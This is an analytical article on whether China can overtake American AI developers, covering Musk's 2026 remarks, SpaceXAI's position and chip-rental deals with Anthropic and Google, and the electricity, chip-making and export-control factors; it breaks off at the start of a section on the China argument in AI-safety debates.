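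At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was at most a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned at the same event that the gap might be widening. Moonshot's admission is fairly convincing because a company launching a product has little reason to play it down. Researchers who speak about the whole country may have other motives, such as persuading their government to get them more chips.

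All these estimates cover models that outsiders can use, and the leading American companies have stronger ones they haven't released. In July, when commentators were saying the American lead had ended, Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Chinese companies also hold models back. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because hackers might use them. But an open-weight developer depends on people using its models, so it has less reason to keep its best one private for long.

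Unreleased models matter more if they speed up work on their successors. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent. A Chinese company can try to distil a model within weeks of its release, but not while only Anthropic's own researchers use it.

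## SpaceXAI and its American rivals

Musk's claim that China is "by far" SpaceXAI's strongest competitor implies that Chinese developers should worry the company more than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do. A few days before his August post, he told employees something different. On or around 15 August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a start-up that makes AI tools for programmers, and Musk joined a video meeting with its staff. According to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, he told them that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing. Gizmodo's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* describes the purchase as an attempt to catch up with OpenAI and especially Anthropic.

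### A late start

Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued it. He started xAI in 2023 to catch up with OpenAI and the other leading developers, and the next year xAI built a large data centre, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 at a valuation of $250 billion. By the end of March, all 11 of Musk's co-founders had left, according to headlines in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily). Lange (2026), in *Elon Musk Is Renaming SpaceX's AI Arm for the Third Time*, counted three names for the unit between February and early October, and SpaceX has since settled on SpaceXSI, for "Super Intelligence".

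Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported in April that some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt Grok because other tools worked better, and that some xAI staff wrote code with Anthropic's Claude instead.

In September 2025 Musk wrote that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". He took this back in July 2026 and named Anthropic as the leader, in the same week that he launched Grok 4.5. *I was clearly wrong* reports that he was replying to an X user who had suggested he could "kill" Anthropic, which by then rented computers from SpaceX. He expected Anthropic to release an even better model soon, and promised never to cut it off in a way that would hurt it badly.

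Musk had a commercial reason to be kind to Anthropic, which was already paying SpaceX more than a billion dollars a month. But he had no such reason to tell Cursor's staff in a private meeting that he was losing. The two remarks agree, and both are hard to reconcile with the claim that his main rival is a Chinese company.

### Where Grok stood

Independent tests from the week before the post rated Grok higher than Musk did. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave the new model 61 points on the firm's index on 12 August, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (63) and Claude Fable 5 (62) scored higher. Grok had improved quickly, from 38 points for version 4.3 to 56 for version 4.5 in July.

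The Chinese model Kimi K3 came just behind Grok on this index. A competitor that is by far the strongest should at least be ahead of the company it competes with.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max came closer on particular kinds of work. It scored 51.3 percent on a banking test, and Grok scored 50.7. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Grok's rating of 1,753 was second to Claude Opus 5's. But Grok's margin of error overlapped with those of Qwen3.8 Max and Claude Fable 5, so the test can't reliably rank those three models. These results make the Chinese developers serious competitors for SpaceXAI but don't put them ahead of Anthropic.

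Grok's standing slipped in the autumn. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a harder version of its index, on which Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so no Grok model can have scored higher. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. The tests had changed since August, so only the rankings can be compared. In August only Anthropic was ahead of SpaceXAI. By late October OpenAI was also ahead, and Google's best model was at least level with Grok.

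### Selling computing to competitors

The best-known evidence of Musk's frustration dates from August, the same month as the China post, but became public only in November. IT之家, relaying a New York Times report of 23 November, says he briefly renamed a group chat with hundreds of his AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete" ("compute" means computing capacity). He had posted figures in the chat that showed the company trailing its competitors. He also made some engineers report every week on why they needed their expensive AI chips, and warned that anyone who wasted them could lose their job.

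The name was a taunt aimed at Musk's own staff, so it overstates his view. Grok 4.6 could compete on test scores in August, but the name accurately described where the money came from.

The arrangement began with SpaceXAI's spare chips, as the company used less than half the capacity of Colossus in 2025. Several executives suggested renting out the rest, but Musk refused until April 2026, when Anthropic asked for capacity. Demand for Claude had grown faster than Anthropic's supply of chips, and the company had been imposing usage limits that annoyed customers. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that the first deal gave Anthropic all of Colossus, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, while SpaceXAI kept the newer Colossus 2. Within two weeks, SpaceX's share prospectus described agreements for capacity at both sites (quoted in Willison, 2026).

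The deals have since grown. The table compares the original Anthropic terms, reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), with the later terms, which IT之家 took from Anthropic's prospectus and a SpaceX filing.

| | Anthropic, May 2026 | Anthropic, after changes up to October | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, due in December 2026 | $920 million |
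| End date | May 2029 | 2029 | June 2029 |
| Total if it runs to the end | nearly $45 billion | up to $120.5 billion | about $30 billion |

Google's deal covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips and began in October. Its total in the table is 33 monthly payments of $920 million, the figure in SpaceX's filing. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a lower monthly figure of roughly $800 million, from the New York Times. Over the summer, SpaceX also discussed leasing capacity to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

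The $120.5 billion is a maximum, because either side can cancel the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice once their initial commitment periods end in January and March 2027. The whole arrangement could end by mid-2027. In Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, Musk says he kept the original commitment short because SpaceX might need the computing capacity back.

### How a supplier can also be a competitor

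Tesla has a similar relationship with BYD, which sells it battery cells and competes with it for car buyers. SpaceX and Anthropic compete to sell AI models, but Anthropic also rents chips from SpaceX to run Claude. If a programmer chooses Claude over Grok, SpaceX loses a subscription but still collects rent from Anthropic.

Google pays about $8,400 a month for each chip, which gives a rough idea of why the rent is so tempting. Grok 4.6 costs customers $6 per million tokens of output, so SpaceX would have to sell 1.4 billion tokens a month from each chip to bring in as much, or about 530 every second. Customers also pay for the text they send to the model, which lowers the target somewhat, but a chip running Grok earns nothing when nobody is using it, while a rented chip brings in money whether or not it is in use. Musk appears to have done a similar calculation. Faisal, again relaying the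 Times, reports that Musk told staff the money each chip earns matters more than benchmark scores.

Renting chips to Anthropic also strengthens a rival, which can use them to serve more customers and build better models that compete with Grok. SpaceX has some protection, because it can keep enough capacity to train its own models and take the rest back at short notice. But it would then lose the rent, which is hard to give up when it is spending so much. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic alone will pay $9.3 billion a quarter. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $14.6 billion and that it spent $19.6 billion on capital investment.

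SpaceX is still developing Grok, and its recent cuts have mostly hit side projects. In September it shut down an animated AI girlfriend, and in November it disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok's image and video generator. It also took Tesla engineers off a joint project to build an AI office worker and assigned them to Grok's core model and its coding ability. Musk had told Cursor's staff that he was losing ground in coding, and the head of the AI unit told employees several times at a November meeting that SpaceX was behind Anthropic. Neither the spending nor the reorganisation looks like a response to China.

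### Users and revenue

SpaceX's AI segment brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, just over half of the company's revenue. That total doesn't show how well Grok is doing, because it also includes rent from Anthropic and Google and revenue from the social network X and Cursor. Most of the growth came from the rent. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that the second quarter's $2.6 billion in AI revenue came almost entirely from renting out chips, and that one customer, apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5 percent of SpaceX's total revenue.

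The AI segment's revenue in 2025, the year before the rentals began, is a better guide to what the company's own products can earn. Tunguz, an investor who analysed the prospectus, puts it at $3.2 billion. Anthropic's full rent will be almost that much every month. Nicolas Owens, a Morningstar analyst, told the Times that SpaceX earns far more from renting out computing than from Grok, and that Grok isn't a leading model.

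Grok's user numbers are less helpful. About 117 million people used its features each month, roughly a fifth of the 550 million who used X. SpaceX builds Grok into X, so many of these people may have tapped a button under a post without choosing Grok over ChatGPT or Claude. A count of paying subscribers would be a fairer comparison, but SpaceX's totals don't include one.

### What Musk may have meant

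The claim about SpaceXAI seems strongest for customers who want a good model at a low price. Grok 4.6 charges $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 5 and $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis found that Grok and Kimi K3 had the same average cost per task, $0.84. A business that finds Claude too expensive could therefore easily find itself choosing between Grok and K3, and it can get K3 from more than one supplier. If SpaceXAI can't beat Anthropic on quality, it needs those customers, and Chinese developers are well placed to take them.

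There is little sign that Musk had this account of Grok's market in mind, although it is sensible. He came closest in January, when he praised the models that Chinese developers give away, but he was explaining why their robots would be hard to beat. When he talked to his employees about losing, he was worried about the expensive American companies.

He may instead have meant China as a country competing with the United States, which fits what he said in the weeks before the post. 每日经济新闻 reported that on 25 July, about two weeks after he named Anthropic as the leader, he told *The Economist* that China would very probably lead in AI at some point and that an American ban on Chinese models wouldn't stop it. He can believe both that an American company leads now and that China will lead later.

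The long-run reading fits for the same reason, and because Musk was replying to his own prediction about the "end game" in rockets. He has also taken a long view of his American competitors. eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* notes that he has pointed out how much younger SpaceXAI is than Anthropic and OpenAI and suggested that their ranking could change. But the parallel with rockets is weak on one point, because in 2011 Musk thought SpaceX had nearly beaten its Western competitors, whereas in AI he would have to overtake at least Anthropic first.

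So the post makes most sense as a remark about China and the United States over a period of years. It was a poor description of SpaceXAI's competition in August 2026. The rental business may, however, have given Musk a commercial reason to worry about China too. If Chinese models took enough customers from Anthropic, Anthropic would need fewer chips and could cancel its agreements with SpaceX, which would cost Musk money even if nobody stopped using Grok.

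## Electricity and chips: Musk's argument that China will take the lead

On 23 July 2026, four weeks before the August post, Musk gave his fullest explanation of why China might overtake the United States in AI. At Tesla's factory in Texas, he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, that AI needs electricity and chips, and that China has plenty of electricity but too few chips. He sees a good chance that China will lead if it fixes the chip shortage.

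Musk is right about the electricity. But American companies can work around most of their power problems by spending money and waiting some months, and China can't yet do the same for chips. His case therefore depends on how soon Chinese factories can make good AI chips in very large numbers, which is the part of his argument he supported least.

### What he told The Economist

The argument is scattered through The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). Put in order, it runs like this:

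1. AI depends on chips and electricity, and whichever is scarcer sets the limit.
2. Outside China, power and cooling are at present slightly scarcer than chips.
3. Inside China, chips are scarcer, because the United States has banned exports of the latest ones.
4. China is closer than most people realise to solving lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light. At some point it will probably have a lot of computing power.
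5. Chinese developers already do well with relatively little computing power, so with a lot of it they would have a good chance of leading.

Musk concluded that "there's a good chance that they are the leaders at some point." Minton Beddoes had just suggested that the Chinese companies *will* lead, but he did not adopt that stronger claim. The magazine's caption for a clip, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk* (2026), also uses "good chance", while a Chinese report on 东方财富网 gave it as "very likely".

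The weaker wording fits the argument better because the conclusion depends on two uncertain steps. Suppose China has a 70 percent chance of ever getting enough computing power, and a 70 percent chance of leading if it does. The chance of both is 49 percent.

Some reports also have Musk dismissing export controls, the rules that forbid or license the sale of certain goods abroad. The same 东方财富网 report is headlined with his supposed view that American controls have limited effect. In the interview, Minton Beddoes mentioned the controls but then asked whether the government should stop American companies from using Chinese models. Musk answered that this wouldn't stop China from becoming the leader. On chips he came close to saying the opposite of the headline, since he blamed the export ban for China's shortage. He evidently expects the ban to matter less once China can make its own, but that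 is a prediction about Chinese factories. (He also proposed that rival companies test each other's models before release, as Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* (2026) reported.)

### Two earlier versions

Musk had made a bolder prediction in an episode of the podcast *Moonshots* published on 6 January 2026. He said that, "based on current trends", China would "far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute", according to Climateer Invest's *Elon Musk says China will 'far exceed the rest of the world'* (2026), a repost of a Business Insider report. He said China would have more electricity than anyone else and "probably" more chips, because it would "figure out the chips".

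Musk gave the oldest and most cautious version of this argument on *Verdict*, Ted Cruz's podcast. He said that America would probably win for the next few years, but that the winner after that would depend on who controlled the factories that make AI chips, and "if more of them are controlled by China, then China will win". Thequotation comes from The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Reveals Key For U.S. To Win AI Race Vs. China*. Musk recorded the interview in March 2025, according to Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’ and Said Elon Musk Told Him*, before both the *Moonshots* forecast and the Economist interview. The News International presented the remarks as new in September 2026, which makes them look like a follow-up to the August post.

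In all three versions, Musk treats chips as what China lacks. Between 2025 and 2026, he began to say more about America's shortage of electricity.

### Why the scarcer input decides

A chip without power does nothing, and neither does a power station without chips to run. The number of chips a country can use is therefore the smaller of two quantities:

chips running = min(chips owned, power available ÷ power per chip)

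Two kilowatts per chip is realistic. SemiAnalysis estimated that an Nvidia GB200 rack, which holds 72 chips, draws about 145 kilowatts before cooling, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. The table applies the formula to two invented countries. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| | Chips owned | Power available | Chips that power could run | Chips running |
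|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of power | 10 million | 10 gigawatts | 5 million | 5 million |
| Short of chips | 1 million | 50 gigawatts | 25 million | 1 million |

The country short of power leaves half its chips idle, so each new power station lets it switch on more of them. Doubling the electricity supply would not let the country short of chips run more AI, because it uses only 2 of the 50 gigawatts it already has.

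Musk said that AI is a function of "whatever the limiting factor is". An article on Huxiu summed up his view as "AI capability = chips × power", which gives quite different answers. By that formula, the chip-poor country would have half the other's capability, even though it runs only a fifth as many chips, and it could draw level by doubling its electricity. Musk was more careful still in January, when he said that one has to pick a date and ask what the limit is then, and that power won't be the limit forever (transcript, Singju Post, 2026).

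The formula leaves out the quality of the chips. A country with slower chips needs more of them, and usually more electricity, to do the same work. China's surplus of power helps here, as long as the country can make the extra chips.

### How large China's electricity lead is

The Chinese figures below come from the country's National Energy Administration and the American ones from the US Energy Information Administration. The data-centre figures are from the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.

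| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 2025 (used in China, generated in the US) | about 10,400 TWh | about 4,400 TWh |
| Generating capacity, end of 2025 | about 3,900 GW | about 1,300 GW |
| Capacity added in 2025 | about 540 GW | about 53 GW |
| Used by data centres, 2024 | about 100 TWh | about 180 TWh |
| Forecast for data centres, 2030 | about 275 TWh | about 420 TWh |

China generates about 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States. Liang and Chen report in *Tesla CEO reveals China's AI edge* that Musk had projected Chinese generation could reach nearly three times the American level in 2026. A ratio of three to one is right for generating *capacity*, the measure that ChatGPT Is Eating the World uses. Comparing capacity overstates China's advantage because much of what it has built recently is solar, and a solar farm's average output over a year is often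 only 15 to 25 percent of its maximum.

Musk also told The Economist that China has more electricity than the United States, Europe and India combined. This is true if Europe means the European Union, but the totals are about equal if it also includes Britain, Norway, Turkey and the other European countries outside the Union.

Musk guessed that China's electricity production would reach four times America's, roughly the ratio of their populations. If Chinese output grows by 5 percent a year and American output doesn't grow at all, that will take about 11 years. If American output grows by 2 percent a year, it will take nearly 18.

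The speed of construction is more impressive than any of these ratios. Peter Diamandis, the host of *Moonshots*, put China's electricity growth at 500 terawatt-hours in a year. That averages 57 gigawatts, enough to run 28 million chips at 2 kilowatts each. Factories, air conditioners and electric cars take most of the added electricity, but Chinese data-centre developers are competing for a growing supply.

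### America's shortage is mostly a queue

American data centres used only about 4 percent of the country's electricity in 2024. The United States has enough power overall but can't deliver it soon enough where it is needed. A company that wants a gigawatt for one site needs a power line, a substation, transformers and a utility willing to promise supply on the hottest afternoon of the year. New power stations face delays too. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American plant completed in 2023 began operating five years after its grid connection was requested.

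Musk has run into this problem himself. In January he said that SpaceXAI, then called xAI, was building its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis beside several high-voltage lines but faced a year's wait to connect to them. The company instead assembled a gigawatt of capacity from gas turbines of 10 to 50 megawatts each. Training a large model makes thousands of chips start and stop at once, so demand for power can drop sharply for a tenth of a second, faster than a turbine can respond. Tesla's Megapack batteries smooth out these swings.

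On-site turbines are an ugly solution, but a company that can afford the chips can afford them. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a 2-kilowatt chip costs about $1,400 a year. Google pays SpaceX about $8,400 a month per chip, or roughly $100,000 a year. Electricity comes to less than 2 percent of that, and would still be only about 4 percent if on-site turbines tripled its price. If a chip sits idle for a year because it has no grid connection, its owner loses the whole $100,000. China's cheap power therefore gives it a small cost advantage, and its ability to supply power quickly is more valuable.

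Money can't remove every constraint on power, because turbines and transformers come from factories that already have orders to fill. Musk complained in January that few gas turbine plants were available. But Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that the existing American grid could take on about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, at the times when the grid is under most strain. By the arithmetic above, that would run 38 million chips. The practical figure is lower because the estimate leaves out local bottlenecks in the lines. Data centres would also have to be willing to slow down or switch to batteries at times such as a heatwave evening.

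Dave Blundin, Diamandis's co-host, raised another objection with Musk. He said that training a frontier model may need a gigawatt of power in one place, but answering users' questions doesn't. If Nvidia's supplier suddenly doubled its output, companies could install the chips wherever there was spare power, use them to serve customers, and bring them together for training later. Musk conceded that nobody would leave chips off forever, but said he was talking about rates and predicted that chip production could outpace the supply of power. He added that he might be wrong.

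*Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Musk repeated the warning at the World Economic Forum in Davos later in January, and that he saw no such problem in China. But that same month he predicted a shortage of chips when he justified Tesla's planned chip factory to investors, and by July he thought power was only "slightly more" of a constraint than chips. Both shortages could be real at different dates. Each also supports something he wants to build or sell. The chip shortage supports the case for the factory, and the power shortage supports the case for Tesla's batteries and the data centres SpaceX hopes to put in orbit.

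### How short of chips China is

Huawei makes the best-known Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series. Jeffrey Kessler, an American commerce official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Colossus, a single data centre that SpaceX rents to Anthropic, contains more Nvidia chips than that. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026.

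Each of those chips is also slower than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which links 384 of its 910C chips, with Nvidia's GB200 rack of 72 chips. Huawei's system was about 1.7 times as fast but drew nearly four times as much power. Each Huawei chip was less than a third as fast as each Nvidia chip, and Huawei's system used about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of calculation.

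This shows that electricity can make up for poor chips, but only if China can make enough of them. If the country in the table that runs 5 million chips used Nvidia's, China would need about 16 million of Huawei's 910C chips and 23 gigawatts to match it. China could easily supply the power, since it added that much capacity about every 16 days in 2025. But at 600,000 chips a year, Huawei would need almost 27 years to make them.

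Huawei will improve its chips and build more of them, but Nvidia is doing that too. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the White House under Joe Biden, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025 that Huawei's total output of AI computing power would be 5 percent of Nvidia's that year, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. He also makes the case in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, where he rejects a remark by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Both men had a position to defend, since McGuire wants to keep the export controls and Nvidia wanted to sell in China. McGuire at least offered figures, though those for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts, and none of them include Huawei's Chinese competitors, such as Cambricon.

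China's electricity supply is growing faster than America's, but McGuire estimates that China's leading chipmaker is falling further behind. If he is even roughly right, "current trends" don't support Musk's January forecast.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15 percent. Its data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese companies had become more secretive about their hardware, so China's true share could be much higher. The estimate also counts chips by the country they are located in, so Nvidia chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count toward Malaysia's total.

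### Lithography

To make a chip, a factory uses a machine to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. It then develops the film, etches or deposits material in the exposed places, and repeats the process for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths of light can draw finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it has never been allowed to sell one to China.

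Chinese factories use older machines that print with light at a wavelength of 193 nanometres. These machines can still draw fine lines by splitting one pattern into several coarser ones and printing them in turn, but each extra exposure takes machine time and risks misalignment. If a chip has 20 critical layers and each exposure leaves 99.5 percent of the chips good, about 90 percent survive with one exposure per layer. With four per layer, 67 percent survive, and the machines have to make four times as many exposures. This is why China can make respectable AI chips but struggles to make millions of them.

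Musk may believe that China is close to a solution because of news he didn't cite. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. McGuire discusses the reports in *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

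ASML had its first prototype EUV machine in 2001, but chips made with these machines didn't reach the market until 2019. China should be quicker, since it knows the method works and has hired people who made it work. It still has to find or develop mirrors polished almost to the width of an atom, a light source that runs for months, and suppliers for thousands of other parts. Musk says producing Optimus in quantity is at least ten times as hard as designing a prototype, and there is no obvious reason why going from prototype to production should be easier for lithography machines.

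AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to avoid slowing it down. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. A Chinese EUV machine wouldn't by itself end China's shortage of this memory.

So "closer than most people realise" could well be true even if China is not yet close. It would be a surprise if factories were making millions of AI chips on Chinese EUV machines before 2030, even on the prototype builders' own timetable.

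### Who controls the factories

Neither country is winning by the test Musk gave Cruz, because nearly all the factories that make advanced AI chips are in Taiwan. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC has begun to make some in Arizona, but most of its advanced production remains in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

Musk warned on *Verdict* that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut the world off from advanced AI chips. China might not get them either, because TSMC's factories depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and engineers who might leave, and fighting could wreck the factories. Both countries would keep the chips they already had. America would lose most of its supply of new ones, while China would lose whatever it still imported but continue making its own. Huawei makes a small fraction of what Nvidia sells,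 but that gap would shrink. This is the quickest route to the Chinese lead that Musk predicts, and it needs no breakthrough in lithography.

### What China can buy in December 2026

In January this year, the US government made it easier to sell China chips that are good but not the best, but since then it has tried to stop China from getting access to the best ones abroad.

| Date | Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
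|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2026 | The government considers licences for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case, where it used to presume refusal | In force |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance that companies with headquarters in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate | In force |
| 16 November 2026 | Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Takes effect in mid-February 2027 |

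The Bureau of Industry and Security made the January change in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 is an older Nvidia chip, but it does about a quarter more arithmetic per second than Huawei's 910C and has faster memory. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the seller has to certify that American customers have enough supply, submit the chips to independent testing in the United States and guard against misuse by remote users.

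Beijing then imposed its own limits on buying H200s. The Information's *China Restricts Nvidia H200s, Meta’s Huge Compute Bet & Apple’s Google Deal* (2026) covered the new restrictions two days before the American rule took effect. The most likely reason for them is that Chinese chipmakers need customers. If so, the government is accepting a worse chip shortage now to build a stronger industry later. That fits Musk's long-run forecast better than his view that only Washington is holding China back.

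The rule on headquarters dates from 2023. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that the government had announced it would drop the larger regulation containing the rule, but the May guidance, a year later, confirmed that the rule was still in effect. Data centres that had received chips without a valid licence could keep using them for the time being.

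Renting was the bigger gap in the US chip restrictions. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best chip could still pay to use one in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). The new rule covers overseas data centres that provide "significant computing power" to companies in restricted countries, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). It doesn't take effect until February, so Chinese developers have time to use or extend their existing contracts.

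The Commerce Department finalised the rule days after Huang resigned from Nvidia, a sequence Combs (2026) also covers in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*. Huang had acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that Nvidia supplies. *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the scandal has sharpened the argument over whether the United States does enough to keep its chips from China, though the timing doesn't prove that the scandal led to the rule.

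### Delaying China and stopping it

Critics say the controls let some chips through and push China to become self-sufficient sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations titled a podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (Council on Foreign Relations), although its guest, McGuire, thinks they are working. The critics' best evidence is the quality of Chinese models. If Moonshot could build Kimi K3 under the controls, the controls evidently don't prevent Chinese companies from building good models.

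They may still prevent better ones, or keep large numbers of users from getting cheap access to them. The American lead widened again in the autumn, when Chinese developers were short of chips, but the shortage was one of several possible causes.

Musk put no date on his forecast, so it doesn't settle the matter. He would be right whether China took the lead in 2029 or 2045, but a delay until 2045 would also be a great success for export controls. The value of a delay depends on what the leader can do with the extra time. If advanced AI speeds up the work of building its successor, a few years could be enough to make the gap permanent. But if followers can copy most advances within months, as they have so far, a delay mainly gives American companies a few years of better profits.

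### Better algorithms

Musk told The Economist that digital intelligence "comes down to" how many chips and how much power a country has. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in what models can do in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

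A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 H200 chips for three months and draw some 64 megawatts. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. At the resulting rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one chip would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds to do the work. Huawei's planned output for 2026 could supply such a cluster many times over.

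China's chip shortage matters mainly because developers use far more computing power on other work than on the final training run. They test hundreds of ideas that fail, generate practice problems, and serve the finished model to millions of people. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Much of the algorithmic progress he describes came from experiments that needed chips, and as models take over more of the research, they will need chips to run.

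Musk made a similar point in January, when he agreed that algorithms alone could make a model of a given size about a hundred times more intelligent on the same computers. That is hard to reconcile with his remark in July, because if such a large improvement is available, a company that finds it first could overtake one with ten times its hardware.

A poorer competitor can benefit from this, and Musk did credit Chinese developers with using their chips efficiently, which Moonshot and DeepSeek have had good reason to do. But an American company can adopt any method they publish and run it on more chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep most of their own methods secret. Better algorithms make a Chinese lead possible without millions of Chinese chips, but not likely, because the side with more chips can also search for better algorithms faster. *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About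 Compute* (Council on Foreign Relations), another episode of the Council's podcast, has a title that supports Musk's view on this question.

### Data centres in space

Musk's answer to the power shortage is for SpaceX to launch satellites that carry AI chips and run them on sunlight, which is nearly constant in the right orbit. In January he said he saw a path to launching 100 gigawatts of these satellites a year, assuming a million tonnes of annual payload at 100 kilowatts per tonne. With 100 tonnes on each Starship, that would take 10,000 launches a year, more than one an hour. SpaceX's Falcon rockets have launched 130 times so far in 2026.

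The weight limit is as demanding as the schedule. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, each 2-kilowatt chip and everything that supports it can weigh only 20 kilograms in total. The chip needs about 6 square metres of solar panel, if the panels convert a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. It also has to radiate its heat away, because there is no air or water to cool it. A flat panel at 60°C radiates roughly 600 watts per square metre from each side, so the chip needs about 1.7 square metres of radiator. No law of physics rules this out, but engineers would have to build it all within the weight limit, and no technician would be nearby to repair a chip that failed in orbit.

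Musk treats the plan as part of the contest with China. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that Musk believes China will otherwise win, and that he is pushing for space data centres, robots and his own chip factories. The plan needs the factories because a hundred gigawatts would power 50 million chips a year, and Musk told The Economist that once satellites had solved the power problem, chips would again be the constraint outside China. America would then have the same shortage as China, though at a far higher level. For as long as most advanced chips come from Taiwan, it would also depend on factories about 100 miles from the Chinese coast.

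## The China argument in the debate on AI safety

People who oppose slowing down AI development often point to China. JD Vance, the American vice president, gave a short version of the argument in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, when he asked whether China would pause too if America did. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Chinese developers are close behind American ones, by three to nine months on most estimates from 2026.
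2. China won't stop if America does.
3. An American pause would therefore hand China the lead.
4. The world would be no safer, because someone would build the same dangerous systems anyway.

Musk accepts the first step of the argument, and he thinks China has a good chance of leading at some point even without an American pause. He also opposes a pause, but he hardly mentions China when he explains why he no longer wants to stop AI.

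### Why Musk stopped asking for a pause

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered xAI as a company earlier that month. Zanny Minton Beddoes brought up the letter when she interviewed him for The Economist on 20 July 2026. She also reminded Musk that he had told Ted Cruz there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of robots wiping out humanity.

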